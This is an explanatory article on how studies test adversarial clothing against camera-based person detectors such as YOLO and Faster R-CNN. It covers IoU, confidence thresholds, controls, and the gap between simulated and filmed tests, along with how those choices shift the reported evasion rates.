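# Testing person detection and identification in live video against adversarial clothing

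## How cameras detect people and how clothing can interfere

Adversarial clothing carries a printed pattern optimised to make a person detector miss or mislabel the wearer. A person detector is a model that draws a box around each person in an image and gives each box a confidence score. Surveillance systems use these detectors to raise alarms, and often pass the boxes to other software that tracks or identifies people. Researchers have published tests of hand-held and wearable patterns against person detectors since 2019, usually with the stated aim of showing how vulnerable security systems are. They report their results as percentages, which are hard to interpret without knowing how a detector processes a frame of video.

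### One frame through a detector

The detectors used most often in these tests belong to the YOLO family. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) described the first one. The software resizes each frame to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid. It predicts two boxes for each cell, so every frame produces 98 candidate boxes, whether the scene is crowded or empty.

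A candidate box consists of five numbers: two for its position, two for its size and one for its confidence. The confidence combines how likely the box is to contain any object with how well the box fits that object. Each cell also produces a probability for every class the model knows, such as "person" or "dog". The model multiplies the box's confidence by the cell's person probability to get the box's person score. For example, a box with confidence 0.8 in a cell with a person probability of 0.9 scores 0.72.

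Most candidates cover background and score close to zero. Others are duplicates, because several neighbouring cells can each produce a good box for the same large person. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression: the software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the next-highest box that remains. Then comes the confidence threshold, the score below which the software discards a box. (Many implementations apply the threshold first. The same boxes survive either way, since a lower-scoring box never deletes a higher-scoring one.)

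The detector outputs a short list of the boxes that remain, each with a label and a score. It has no separate signal for "nobody here", so if no box remains over a person, the next piece of software receives nothing about that person. The attack in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lowers the scores so that the threshold removes the boxes.

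Whether a person counts as "missed" therefore depends on both the detector and its threshold. Suppose a pattern lowers the wearer's score from 0.72 to 0.3. The detector would miss the wearer at a threshold of 0.4, the working point used in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), but would still detect them at 0.25. The speed benchmarks in *GTR* (2026) run several YOLO versions at a threshold of 0.001, which would keep almost any box and cause an alarm system to go off constantly.

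*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current detector with two alternative output stages. One produces 8,400 candidates per image and needs non-maximum suppression afterwards. The other, the default, produces at most 300 boxes without that step but is slightly less accurate. Skipping non-maximum suppression also means that engineers don't have to tune its overlap limit by hand, a requirement noted in *YOLO26* (2025). Someone still has to choose the confidence threshold for either stage.

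### Measuring overlap

The standard measure of overlap between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

If a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, its area is 20,000 pixels. Suppose the detector outputs a box of the same size, but 20 pixels too far right and 20 too low. The two boxes share a region of 80 by 180 pixels, or 14,400. Together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 14,400 = 25,600. The IoU is 14,400 / 25,600, about 0.56. If the error to the right grows to 40 pixels, the shared area falls to 10,800, the combined area rises to 29,200, and the IoU drops to 0.37.

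In their error analysis, Redmon and colleagues counted a box with the right label as correct if its IoU was above 0.5, and as a localisation error if it was between 0.1 and 0.5. Under that rule, the first box counts as a detection of the person and the second does not, although the difference would hardly matter to a guard watching the screen. The choice of rule therefore affects which frames researchers count as successful evasions.

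The detector also uses IoU in non-maximum suppression, which compares predicted boxes with each other and removes the lower-scoring box when a pair's IoU exceeds a set limit. The *GTR* benchmarks set this limit at 0.7, so two boxes predicted for the same person with an IoU of 0.56 would both remain, and the person would be detected twice.

### Speed and detector families

Redmon and colleagues took "real time" to mean at least 30 frames per second, which leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame. Their base model ran at 45 frames per second on a graphics card of the time. Faster R-CNN, then a leading alternative, ran at 7 in its more accurate version and 18 in a lighter one. Speed is a much weaker constraint now. Jocher and colleagues report that the five sizes of YOLO26 take 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA T4 processor, or roughly 85 to 590 images per second. A working camera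 system also has to decode the video and run any steps after detection.

The frame rate matters for clothing because the basic detector processes each frame separately. If someone takes ten seconds to cross the view of a camera recording 30 frames per second, the detector runs 300 times.

Three families of detector appear in the tests:

- **Two-stage detectors**, of which Faster R-CNN is the usual example, first propose regions that might contain something and then classify and refine each region.
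- **One-stage detectors**, including the YOLO line, skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes across the whole image in one pass.
- **Transformer-based detectors**, such as DETR and its faster descendants, output a fixed-size set of predictions. Training matches each real object to exactly one prediction, so these models need no non-maximum suppression.

Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, tested a clothing pattern on ten detectors from all three families, seven of them one-stage. Earlier studies often used one or two detectors. Jocher and colleagues call YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, though this is a vendor's judgement about its own product line. The name also covers a decade of models with different designs and training, so a result against YOLOv2, the target of the best-known early tests, does not show how the same clothing would perform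 against YOLO26.

### Four tasks that press reports merge

Detecting a person is only one of the things that surveillance software does with video. Four tasks matter here:

| Task | Question | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Person detection | Is there a person in this frame, and where? | Boxes with scores |
| Tracking | Which boxes in successive frames belong to the same person? | One path per person |
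| Re-identification | Has another camera, or this one earlier, recorded the same person, judging by the whole body? | Likely matches |
| Face recognition | Whose face is this? | A match against stored faces |

The last two are forms of person identification. Researchers build different models for these tasks and attack them with different objects. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes separate leading systems and separate research on attacks for detection, tracking and identification. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists printed T-shirts as attacks on person detection, a printed patch as an attack on re-identification, and eyeglasses, make-up and a hat sticker as attacks on face recognition.

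News coverage tends to blur the difference between detecting a person and identifying one. Biometric Update's *Researchers look for biometric systems’ blind spots* presented a T-shirt as a problem for "biometric systems", although the researchers had tested it on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, neither of which distinguishes one person from another. In Biometric Update's *Novel techniques that can ‘trick’ object detection systems sounds familiar alarm*, an unnamed security official goes straight from patterns that defeat object detectors to systems that identify people by face or gait. A shirt that prevents a model from detecting its wearer does not change the wearer's face, so researchers have to measure separately whether other tasks, such as face recognition, also fail.

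YOLO does not link a person's box in one frame to their box in the previous frame, as a tracker would. Redmon and colleagues added a little to the confusion between detection and tracking by writing that YOLO, attached to a webcam, "functions like a tracking system". It looks like one on screen because the boxes move with the people.

### How a pattern lowers the score

Training a detector means adjusting the model until its boxes match the people in a large set of photographs. To optimise an adversarial pattern, software keeps the model fixed and adjusts the pattern instead. It places the current pattern on people in photographs, or on a simulated figure, and runs the detector on the result. It then works out which small changes to the pattern would lower the person score, makes them, and repeats the process.

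A pattern that works in one photograph is of little use on a moving person, so the software simulates many views, varying the pattern's size and angle, the lighting and the blur. It then searches for the pattern that gives the lowest average person score from the detector across those views. Nguyen and colleagues describe most physical attacks this way, with an added term that keeps the pattern printable. The score can still be high in some views when the average is low, and the simulated views may not resemble those of a particular camera.

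These patterns are plainly visible. Purely digital attacks can change an image too slightly for people to notice, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, such changes usually do not survive printing and filming.

Thys and colleagues used a patch of random noise as a control, to separate the effect of their optimised pattern from the effect of covering part of a body. They inserted patches digitally into photographs of pedestrians and measured recall, the share of people the detector still found. Recall was 87.14% with the noise patch and 26.46% with their best optimised patch. Without a patch it was necessarily 100%, because the same detector had drawn the reference boxes. In one variant, YOLOv2 detected an object where the patch was but labelled it a teddy bear. Such mislabelling also hides a person from any software that reads only the "person" boxes.

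### What the designer of the pattern knows

The optimiser needs information about the detector, and results depend heavily on how much it has. Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the designer has the model's structure and learned parameters, and can calculate directly how each change to the pattern affects the score. With black-box access, the designer can only submit images and read the predictions, perhaps using them to train a substitute model. With grey-box access, the designer knows the model's structure but not its parameters.

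Somebody who walks past an unfamiliar camera usually has less than any of these, since the system gives them no response. They can hope for transfer, meaning that a pattern optimised against one detector also works on another. A transfer test runs the pattern on a detector that wasn't used in the optimisation. Wei and colleagues are optimistic about transfer, but the early experiments on people give less reason for optimism. Thys and colleagues reported that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, wrote that transferability drops sharply when a pattern is used in the physical world. Xu and colleagues responded by optimising one pattern against YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN together. That is a reasonable approach, but success on both detectors is then a white-box result and doesn't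 show whether the pattern would work on a third.

### From a cardboard square to whole outfits

Thys and colleagues' patch was a square about 40 centimetres wide that a person held in front of the body. They tested it digitally and on film, but gave no success rate for the film, saying only that the patch worked quite well if the holder kept it in the right position. They expected that a good simulation of clothing would make a T-shirt version possible.

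Xu and colleagues produced one the following year. Cloth wrinkles as the wearer moves, and a pattern optimised for a flat board does not allow for that. When they printed the 2019 patch on a shirt and filmed a person in it, its attack success rate (ASR), roughly the share of frames in which the detector misses the wearer, was 18% against YOLOv2. Their own design, which modelled the deformation of the fabric, reached 57% on film and 74% in the digital test. (Biometric Update gave 63% for the filmed shirt, probably from an earlier version of the paper.)

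A print on the chest has to face the camera to work. When the wearer turns, the camera captures only a distorted piece of it. In 2022, Hu and colleagues addressed this by having T-shirts, skirts and dresses made from cloth covered in a texture designed so that any part of it should interfere with detection. These clothes were conspicuous. AdvCaT, a 2023 design that Wang and colleagues use as a comparison, instead resembled ordinary camouflage.

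These designers had all optimised over single frames. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) optimised a shirt, trousers and hat together over entire simulated walks, giving extra weight to the frames where the detector was still most confident. Their known target was YOLOv3, which was an old model by then.

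In August 2026, Wang and colleagues reported an average attack success rate (ASR) of 86.2% across detectors for a new camouflage design. In their comparison, the 2019 patch method scored 12.6%. The same method had cut recall to about 26% in its designers' digital test and had reached an 18% success rate on a filmed T-shirt. The three tests applied the patch to different things and used different images, and the T-shirt test also used different detectors, so none of these figures can be treated as the patch's general success rate.

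## How a clothing test is set up, from simulation to filmed video

Most published tests of adversarial clothing follow the same stages. Researchers choose a detector, optimise a pattern against it and score the pattern in a digital test, which inserts or renders it in images. For the physical test, they print the pattern on a garment, film someone wearing it and score frames from the video. Published success rates vary so much partly because teams make different choices at each stage.

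### The 2020 T-shirt test

The T-shirt test by Xu and colleagues is a useful example because they described most stages in detail and reported digital and filmed results for the same patterns. They used ready-made versions of two detectors that are now old, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, trained on COCO, a public set of labelled photographs covering 80 kinds of object. Their percentages don't predict results for a current detector, but later teams still go through much the same stages.

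To get footage of moving cloth, the researchers first filmed people in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard, because software can locate the corners of the squares in each frame and work out how the fabric has stretched and folded. They recorded 40 videos of 5 to 10 seconds each, 2,003 frames in total. The paper's main text lists all 40 as training videos and 10 others for the digital test, but an appendix divides the same 2,003 frames into 30 training videos (1,469 frames) and 10 digital test videos (534 frames). The appendix is probably right, because its counts for each location add up.

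They then optimised the pattern against the detectors, as described earlier. It is important to keep some footage out of this process for measurement, because the pattern can come to depend on incidental details in the frames used to optimise it, such as a particular wall behind the wearer. Its score on those frames will therefore be too high.

For the digital test, software replaces the checkerboard in each reserved frame with the pattern, bends it to follow the cloth and runs the detector on the result. This costs little and lets researchers try any number of patterns on exactly the same walk and in the same light. However, Xu and colleagues filmed their digital test videos in the same places as the training videos, so the test shows little about how well a pattern works in new surroundings. The test also doesn't include printing the pattern or filming it with a camera.

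They then printed the pattern on a white T-shirt and the comparison patterns on shirts of the same style. Later, they filmed 24 videos on an iPhone X. Each showed two or three people walking side by side or at different distances from the camera, with one wearing the adversarial shirt and another in ordinary clothes. Some videos used people and places that did not appear in the training footage. The team resized every frame to 416 by 416 pixels before running the detectors.

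The 24 videos yielded 928 frames, or about 39 each. If they were as long as the training videos, the team kept roughly four to eight frames per second, far fewer than a phone records. Neighbouring frames of a walk still look very similar, and a detector that misses the wearer in one will probably miss them in the next. The 928 frames therefore provide much less evidence than 928 separate sightings would, and the number of videos is a better guide to the size of the test. The detectors processed saved footage rather than a live feed, as in all the filmed tests described below.

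### From 74% to 57%

These are the ASR figures from the two stages, with the share of the digital score that disappeared on film:

| Pattern | Detector | Digital ASR | Filmed ASR | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New T-shirt design | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% | 23% |
| New T-shirt design | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% | 23% |
| Same design without the cloth model | YOLOv2 | 48% | 37% | 23% |
| Same design without the cloth model | Faster R-CNN | 34% | 26% | 24% |
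| 2019 patch | YOLOv2 | 24% | 18% | 25% |
| 2019 patch | Faster R-CNN | 22% | 14% | 36% |

Xu and colleagues describe the drop from the digital test to film as around 10%, but their own design lost 17 percentage points against YOLOv2. The earlier patch lost only 6 points, from 24% to 18%, because its digital score was lower. The relative losses were surprisingly consistent, with five of the six combinations losing about a quarter of their digital score. The patterns ranked in the same order on film as in the digital test.

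The filmed test used a printed shirt, new walks, and some new people and places, and any of these could have lowered the score. To isolate the effect of printing, a team could film the same person repeating the same walk in the checkerboard shirt and in the printed one, then compare the scores for the inserted pattern and the printed pattern. Xu and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

The pattern that scores best in the digital test can also do worse than others on film. One version of their pattern, with finer detail, scored 82% digitally but only 51% on film. They suggest that a real camera may not capture such sharp detail well. They chose the smoother version because it gave the best balance between digital and filmed results, so the filmed results helped to select the pattern. If they made that choice using the same videos that produced the 57%, that figure is slightly inflated,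 because it is the score of the best of several candidates.

### Newer test designs

When someone walks towards a camera, the footage mostly shows their chest. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had each of two actors turn in circles in front of the camera and took evenly spaced frames from the video, so that every side of the body counted equally. They also drew the reference boxes around the actors by hand. If a detector's own boxes are used as the reference, anyone it misses from the start drops out of the count.

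The turning test gives a fair average over viewing directions and is easy to repeat with another outfit. It is less informative about a person crossing a lobby, who faces some directions longer than others and whose clothes move differently with each stride. The two actors were also similar, both between 178 and 188 centimetres tall and in their twenties.

The filmed test also appears to be small. All percentages in the main table of filmed results are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each comes from 128 frames. The best-known result, an ASR of 96.09% against a detector with no defence, would then be 123 of 128 frames. A single frame would change it by 0.8 points, so the two decimal places overstate its precision.

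*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. The clothing targets detectors that combine an ordinary camera image with a thermal one, so the team filmed with a phone and a thermal camera at the same time. Five volunteers appeared in groups of two, three or four, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from all sides. The team recorded 116 videos and took one frame per second from each camera, which gave 5,220 visible-thermal pairs, so the videos averaged 45 seconds.

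Frames taken a second apart are less alike than consecutive ones, and an average across varied scenes is more informative than an average from a single room. But a detector running at 30 frames per second would have 29 more chances to find the wearer between one sampled frame and the next. The test can therefore estimate how often the detector misses the wearer, but it can't show whether anyone went undetected for a whole walk.

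Zhou and colleagues generated 2,160 videos in which a computer model of a man of standard build, wearing simulated clothes, walks at about one metre per second against a still photograph. The software records exactly where the figure is, so every frame can be used without anyone having to draw boxes. It can also repeat the walk with one thing changed. When the team changed the simulated T-shirt from denim to cotton and then to chiffon, the detector missed the figure in an average of 90% to 92% of frames. Filming that comparison would have required three garments and three identical walks. But the result depends on how well the software imitates the fabrics, and the team made the real shirt and trousers only in polyester.

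The researchers also filmed 200 clips of people wearing the printed outfit. On average, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 94.7% of a video's frames in simulation and 86.2% on film. The share of videos in which it never detected the wearer fell further, from 73.6% to 39.6%, because a few detections in a clip hardly change the average but mean that the wearer no longer evaded detection completely. The size of the gap between digital and physical tests therefore depends partly on which measure the researchers use.

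### What the controls are for

Detectors also miss people in ordinary clothes because of darkness, distance or somebody standing in the way. Without a control, those misses count as successes for the pattern.

The results from Zhu and colleagues show how much this can matter. In their digital test, the detectors missed people in ordinary clothes 0.2% to 0.4% of the time, depending on the detector. On film, the figure was between 9.4% and 19.6%, with an average of about 14%. Their adversarial clothing had an average ASR of 99.6% digitally and 71.0% on film, a fall of about 29 points. Subtracting the misses for ordinary clothes from both figures leaves about 99% and 57%, a fall of more than 42 points. (Subtraction is a rough correction, but it is better than none.)

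The correction makes an even bigger difference for an older patch in the same study. Its average ASR was about 13% in the digital test and 27.5% on film, but after subtraction both figures are about 13 points. The raw figure roughly doubled because the filmed people were harder to detect, not because the patch worked better.

In the test by Xu and colleagues, this problem was probably minor, because both detectors found over 97% of people in ordinary clothes at the confidence threshold used. Zhou and colleagues don't give a comparable rate in their main results. Their simulated cameras looked down on the figure at steep angles, and with one of the weaker comparison patterns, the detector missed the figure in 7% of frames at 40 degrees and 53% at 70 degrees. The pattern might have caused this, or YOLOv3 might often miss people seen from steeply above, whatever they wear. Running the same videos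 with plain clothes would have settled the question.

A random pattern, like the noise patch in the 2019 test, shows whether busy clothing confuses a detector even without optimisation. In the digital test by Zhu and colleagues, a random pattern raised one detector's miss rate from 0.2% to 15.6%. On film, the average miss rate with the random pattern was about 14%, the same as for ordinary clothes, so the advantage of their adversarial clothing on film must come from something more specific than a busy pattern. For a fair comparison, the random garment should have the same cut and materials as the adversarial one.

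The third common control is a second person in ordinary clothes, in the same frame as the wearer. If the detector finds this person and misses the wearer, the frame can't have been too dark or blurred for the detector to work at all. Xu and colleagues say that a frame in their digital test counted as a success only if the detector did both. But they couldn't always make this check, because half of their 40 checkerboard videos showed only one person.

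A filmed test works best with two controls. A second person in the frame can show that the detector was working in that frame. But that person has a different body, stands somewhere else, perhaps closer to the camera or in better light, and may even block the view of the wearer, so this control can't show whether the detector would have found the wearer in other clothes. To check this, the wearer has to repeat the walk in an ordinary outfit, ideally a few minutes later in the same light.

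Zhang and colleagues tested a random texture digitally, but their main filmed results compare only adversarial outfits. In those results, one detector that they had strengthened against attacks missed the wearer of one outfit in only 5.47% of frames, so that detector evidently had little trouble detecting the actors as they turned. The same may be true of the other detectors, but filming the actors in ordinary clothes would have tested this directly.

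### The case for simulation

Sunlight, shadows and camera angle are never exactly the same in two filmed tests. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *PADetBench* that this makes filmed comparisons between patterns unfair, and that researchers cannot tell how much progress the field has made. They also say that filming is slow and expensive. They therefore built a benchmark in CARLA, a driving simulator that runs on a game engine, where they can place different patterns on the same figure under identical conditions.

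Lian and colleagues generated 7,200 images for each pattern, covering every combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three locations. They also generated matching sets with no pattern and with random noise. The benchmark covers vehicles as well as people. For person detection, they tested 13 patterns, including the 2019 patch and the 2020 T-shirt design, against 48 detectors.

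They also calculate ASR differently, as the relative fall from the result without a pattern:

ASR = 1 − (recall with the pattern / recall without it)

If a detector finds 90% of the figures in plain clothes and 72% of those wearing the pattern, the ASR is 1 − 72/90, or 20%. The usual definition would give 28%, because it also counts the 10% of figures that the detector misses in plain clothes. The formula therefore includes the ordinary-clothes control. The result is negative when the pattern makes figures easier to detect.

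Most of the person patterns scored below 20%, much lower than the rates their inventors had reported, and some scored below zero against some detectors. Lian and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Their detectors are newer and more robust than the original targets, and their conditions are broader and harder. They checked the second reason by removing rain, snow, fog, darkness and long distances for several attacks, which became noticeably more effective. That check reproduced results from a study of vehicle camouflage, so it is only indirect evidence about clothing.

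Another possible explanation is that the simulator changes how well the patterns work. *PADetBench* places the pattern file directly on the surface of a game character, with no printer, real fabric or real camera in between. *AdvScene* (2026) lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing artefacts and sensing noise as the main variations that a physical pattern has to withstand. The simulator gives researchers excellent control over the first three, but does not reproduce a particular printer or camera. Lian and colleagues give the loss in going from digital to physical patterns as a reason why filmed comparisons are difficult, but their limitations section discusses only extending the benchmark to other vision tasks. They invite readers to pick out the simulated images from a set in which every image is simulated. This shows that the images can fool people, but a detector may respond to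 differences that people don't notice.

Printing and filming can remove most of a pattern's effect. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches inserted digitally lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but the same patches printed as stickers lowered it only to 0.90. The paper attributes the difference to colour changes in printing and to pixel values that fluctuate from moment to moment, even in controlled conditions. Clothes would add folds and movement, which the sticker test did not include.

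Body shape can also make a design that works in simulation fail on a real person. *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, a blog post by a researcher at the American contractor Two Six Technologies, describes two designs made of coloured tape that hid a person in simulation but failed in photographs. The simulated tape always faced the camera squarely and had no shadows on it, whereas the real tape followed the curves of the body. This is an anecdote about two abandoned ideas, but it is useful because researchers seldom publish such failures.

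A simulator could still be useful if it ranked patterns correctly, even if its percentages were wrong. The evidence on this is mixed. Zhou and colleagues tested four versions of their outfit in simulation and on film, and the average share of missed frames ranked them in the same order both times. But the share of videos with no detection at all ranked two of the versions differently. In simulation it was 43.1% for one and 22.2% for the other, while on film it was 4.2% for the first and 12.5% for the second.

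Zhang and colleagues found a larger reversal when they compared defences for a detector. Against their most broadly effective outfit, a defence called Jedi ranked first of nine in the digital test but only fifth on film, where the detector using it missed the wearer in 87.5% of frames. The researchers attribute the reversal to the limited realism of their rendering. Some of it may also come from the change of measure, because they scored the digital test by average precision, which summarises a detector's performance over all confidence thresholds, and the filmed test by ASR at a single threshold.

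Running both simulated and physical tests may not reveal whether their results differ, or why. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tested printed patterns for vehicles viewed from above. The success rate was 12.1% in simulation and, based on the physical test, probably no higher than 13.3% in reality. These results are consistent, but the physical sample was too small to reveal a difference. The physical test also used a diecast model car under indoor lighting, so any difference could have come from the rendering, the printer and material, or the use of a toy car indoors instead of a real one outside.

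Filmed tests can have some of a simulator's control if they change one thing at a time. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) did this with real people, moving a printed patch in steps from side to side and from top to bottom and filming from several viewpoints. In the hardest cases, the patches failed under most of the shifts and rotations. A team can't repeat the same sunlight this way, but it can test with real ink, cloth and cameras.

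## Which frames count as a successful evasion

After filming, researchers run the detector and get a list of boxes for every frame. To turn those lists into a success rate, they must decide which frames count as misses and how to combine the frames of each video. Either decision can change the published rate by tens of percentage points, even with the same footage and detector.

### The rule for one frame

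Most tests use some version of the same rule. The detector has found the wearer if it outputs a box that has the label "person", scores above the confidence threshold and overlaps the wearer's true box by more than a set IoU. If no box meets all three conditions, the frame counts as a successful evasion. The per-frame attack success rate (ASR) is the share of such frames:

ASR = frames in which no box meets the conditions / all test frames

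Research teams choose very different numbers for the conditions, and three recent papers add to the range. Yan, Liu and colleagues (*VFACamou*, 2026) tested camouflage clothing meant to evade drones. Huang, Ren and colleagues (*AdvSerial*, 2026) tested clothing against high-mounted roadside cameras. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) covers clothing meant to evade thermal cameras. The table lists the highest confidence thresholds first, which make it easiest for a frame to count as an evasion.

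| Test | Minimum score | Minimum IoU | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 0.7 | No figure given | In the digital test, the detector must also find the person in ordinary clothes |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* | 0.7 | 0.5 | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.6 | 0.5 | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, filmed test | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
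| Yan and colleagues, main digital test | 0.5 | 0.1 | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |

A box that scores 0.6 and fits the wearer exactly would count as a miss for Xu and colleagues but as a detection for Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a stricter standard for their 86.2% evasion rate on film than Xu and colleagues did for their 57%. The two tests also used different detectors and camera positions, so there is no simple way to convert one figure into the other.

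The extra condition in the digital test by Xu and colleagues makes their rule stricter in another respect. Suppose that, out of 100 frames, the detector misses only the wearer in 60, misses both people in 10 and finds the wearer in 30. The ASR is 60% under their rule and would be 70% without the extra condition. Leaving out the 10 frames in which the detector found nobody would give 60 out of 90, or 67%.

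A wrong label usually counts as an evasion, as it does for Yan and colleagues. However, a system that also raises alarms for other kinds of object could still react to the wearer.

### One clip, three success rates

Suppose someone in adversarial clothing crosses a camera's view in ten seconds, which gives 300 frames. The detector places its box accurately in every frame, but its confidence score varies. The score is above 0.7 in 30 frames, between 0.5 and 0.7 in another 30, between 0.3 and 0.5 in 40, and below 0.3 in the remaining 200.

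| Confidence threshold | Frames with a detection | Frames without | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 270 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 240 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 200 | 67% |

All three figures come from the same walk. The wearer does not stay hidden for the whole clip at any of these thresholds, because even at 0.7 the detector finds them in 30 frames, or one second of video.

A working system needs a threshold that balances detection against false alarms, as Xu and colleagues point out, so researchers shouldn't simply choose a low one to make the test harder for the clothing. Their control shows that the detectors could still find people in ordinary clothes at a threshold of 0.7. It doesn't show how many false alarms the detectors would produce at 0.4. If there were few, an operator could lower the threshold and find some of the wearers that the test counted as missed.

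The same threshold can also be stricter for one detector than for another. Xu and colleagues used a box's confidence score for YOLOv2 and the probability of the "person" class for Faster R-CNN, so there is no particular reason to expect 0.7 to be equally strict for both. A fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold so that all of them produce the same number of false alarms per hour on footage without adversarial clothing. Testers could also report results at several thresholds, as Yan and colleagues did for their filmed test, so that readers can look up the one closest to their own.

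Any control has to use the same threshold, since a high one also makes the detector miss more people in ordinary clothes. At a threshold of 0.7, the digital test in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* gave an ASR of 4.65% for ordinary clothing, 38.19% for a random pattern and 86.38% for the optimised pattern. The relative formula from Lian and colleagues' simulator benchmark adjusts for such misses. It gives 1 − 13.62/95.35, or about 86%, with ordinary clothing as the reference, so the correction changes little, and 1 − 13.62/61.81, or 78%, with the random pattern as the reference. Most of the effect still comes from the optimisation, but the 86.38% alone doesn't show that an unoptimised pattern already evaded the detector more than a third of the time.

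### Why a stricter overlap rule raises the success rate

Raising the IoU threshold makes it easier for a frame to count as an evasion. Suppose the detector finds only the wearer's head and shoulders and draws a box covering the top quarter of the true box. The IoU is 0.25, so the frame counts as a detection if the threshold is 0.1 and as an evasion if it is 0.5, even though the detector has correctly reported a person there.

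In Zhou and colleagues' simulated videos, the share of frames that counted as evasions rose from 87.3% with a minimum IoU of 0.01 to 94.2% with 0.1, 94.3% with 0.3 and 96.3% with 0.5. They interpret the rise as further evidence that the clothing works, because the detector fails both to recognise the body and to locate it. However, the extra 9 points come from frames in which the detector output a fairly confident person box that overlapped the figure, but not closely enough to meet the 0.5 minimum. A guard who receives an alarm for any person box would count many of those frames as detections.

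Most of that increase comes between 0.01 and 0.1. A box with so little overlap may belong to something beside the person, so it would be a mistake to count all of those frames as detections. Zhou and colleagues similarly note that a very loose limit introduces noise and a very strict one exaggerates the success of the attack. Their choice of 0.1 seems reasonable for deciding whether the detector found someone. A higher limit makes more sense if later software needs an accurate box, for example to crop an image of the whole person. In a crowd, a box around a neighbour can also overlap the wearer enough to pass a low limit and count as a detection of the wearer.

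The effect can be much larger with other clothing. Yan and colleagues ran several designs digitally against Faster R-CNN, keeping the confidence threshold at 0.5 and changing only the minimum IoU:

| Design | IoU 0.01 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 texture by Hu and colleagues | 8.12% | 12.08% | 37.22% | 62.20% |
| UV-Attack, a 2025 design | 43.96% | 43.28% | 45.42% | 46.60% |
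| New design by Yan and colleagues | 93.10% | 93.02% | 93.34% | 93.18% |

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the 2022 texture's success rate is about 16 points higher than UV-Attack's, but at 0.1 it is 31 points lower. In roughly half the cases, Faster R-CNN must have placed a confident but badly fitting box on the figure wearing the 2022 texture. With YOLOv8, the same texture's success rate was between 26% and 29% at every threshold, so the threshold's effect depends on the detector as well as the pattern.

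Some small differences in these results are noise. Rescoring the same boxes with a higher IoU threshold can only raise the ASR or leave it unchanged. But the 2022 texture's ASR against YOLOv8 falls from 28.06% to 26.58% between thresholds of 0.01 and 0.1, and one of the weaker designs in the test by Zhou and colleagues falls from 40.9% to 40.7% between 0.1 and 0.3. The columns probably come from separate runs with different random scenes, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one design is better than another.

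### Average precision

Average precision (AP) is the usual score for comparing detectors, and it avoids the choice of a confidence threshold. It combines precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of real people it finds. To calculate it, software sorts all the boxes in the test set by score and goes down the list. Each time it reaches a correct box, it notes the precision up to that point. In its simplest form:

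AP = sum of those precision values / number of real people

Suppose a test set contains four people, and the detector outputs five boxes with scores of 0.9 (correct), 0.8 (correct), 0.6 (a coat stand), 0.4 (correct) and 0.1 (a shadow). The detector misses the fourth person. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct box, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so the AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4, or about 69%.

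Now suppose all four people put on clothing that halves their scores, while the coat stand and the shadow keep theirs. The coat stand moves to the top of the list, and the correct boxes follow at 0.45, 0.4 and 0.2. The AP falls to (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4, or 48%. The change looks much larger at a fixed threshold of 0.5, where the detector found two of the four people before and now finds none, so the ASR rises from 50% to 100%.

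Without the coat stand, the AP would have been 75% both before and after, because AP depends only on the order of the boxes. This makes AP useful for assessing what a detector could do with a better threshold, but less useful for assessing an installed system whose threshold is fixed.

A very low AP is strong evidence of evasion. In the digital test by Zhang and colleagues, who used an IoU of 0.5, an undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.52% on figures in a random texture and 0.03% on figures in the adversarial one. With the adversarial texture, almost no correct boxes ranked above the false ones, so lowering the confidence threshold would hardly have helped. But the gap between an AP and 100% is not the clothing's success rate, because AP can be well below 100% without adversarial clothing. FCOS, another undefended detector in the same test, had an AP of only 63.67% with the random texture.

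### Scores for a whole video

AP and ASR work as well on unrelated photographs as on video. Zhou and colleagues proposed three scores for video, each depending on a different feature of the clip.

**Sequence-level ASR (SeqASR)** is the share of successful frames within each video, averaged over the videos:

SeqASR = average over videos of (successful frames / frames in that video)

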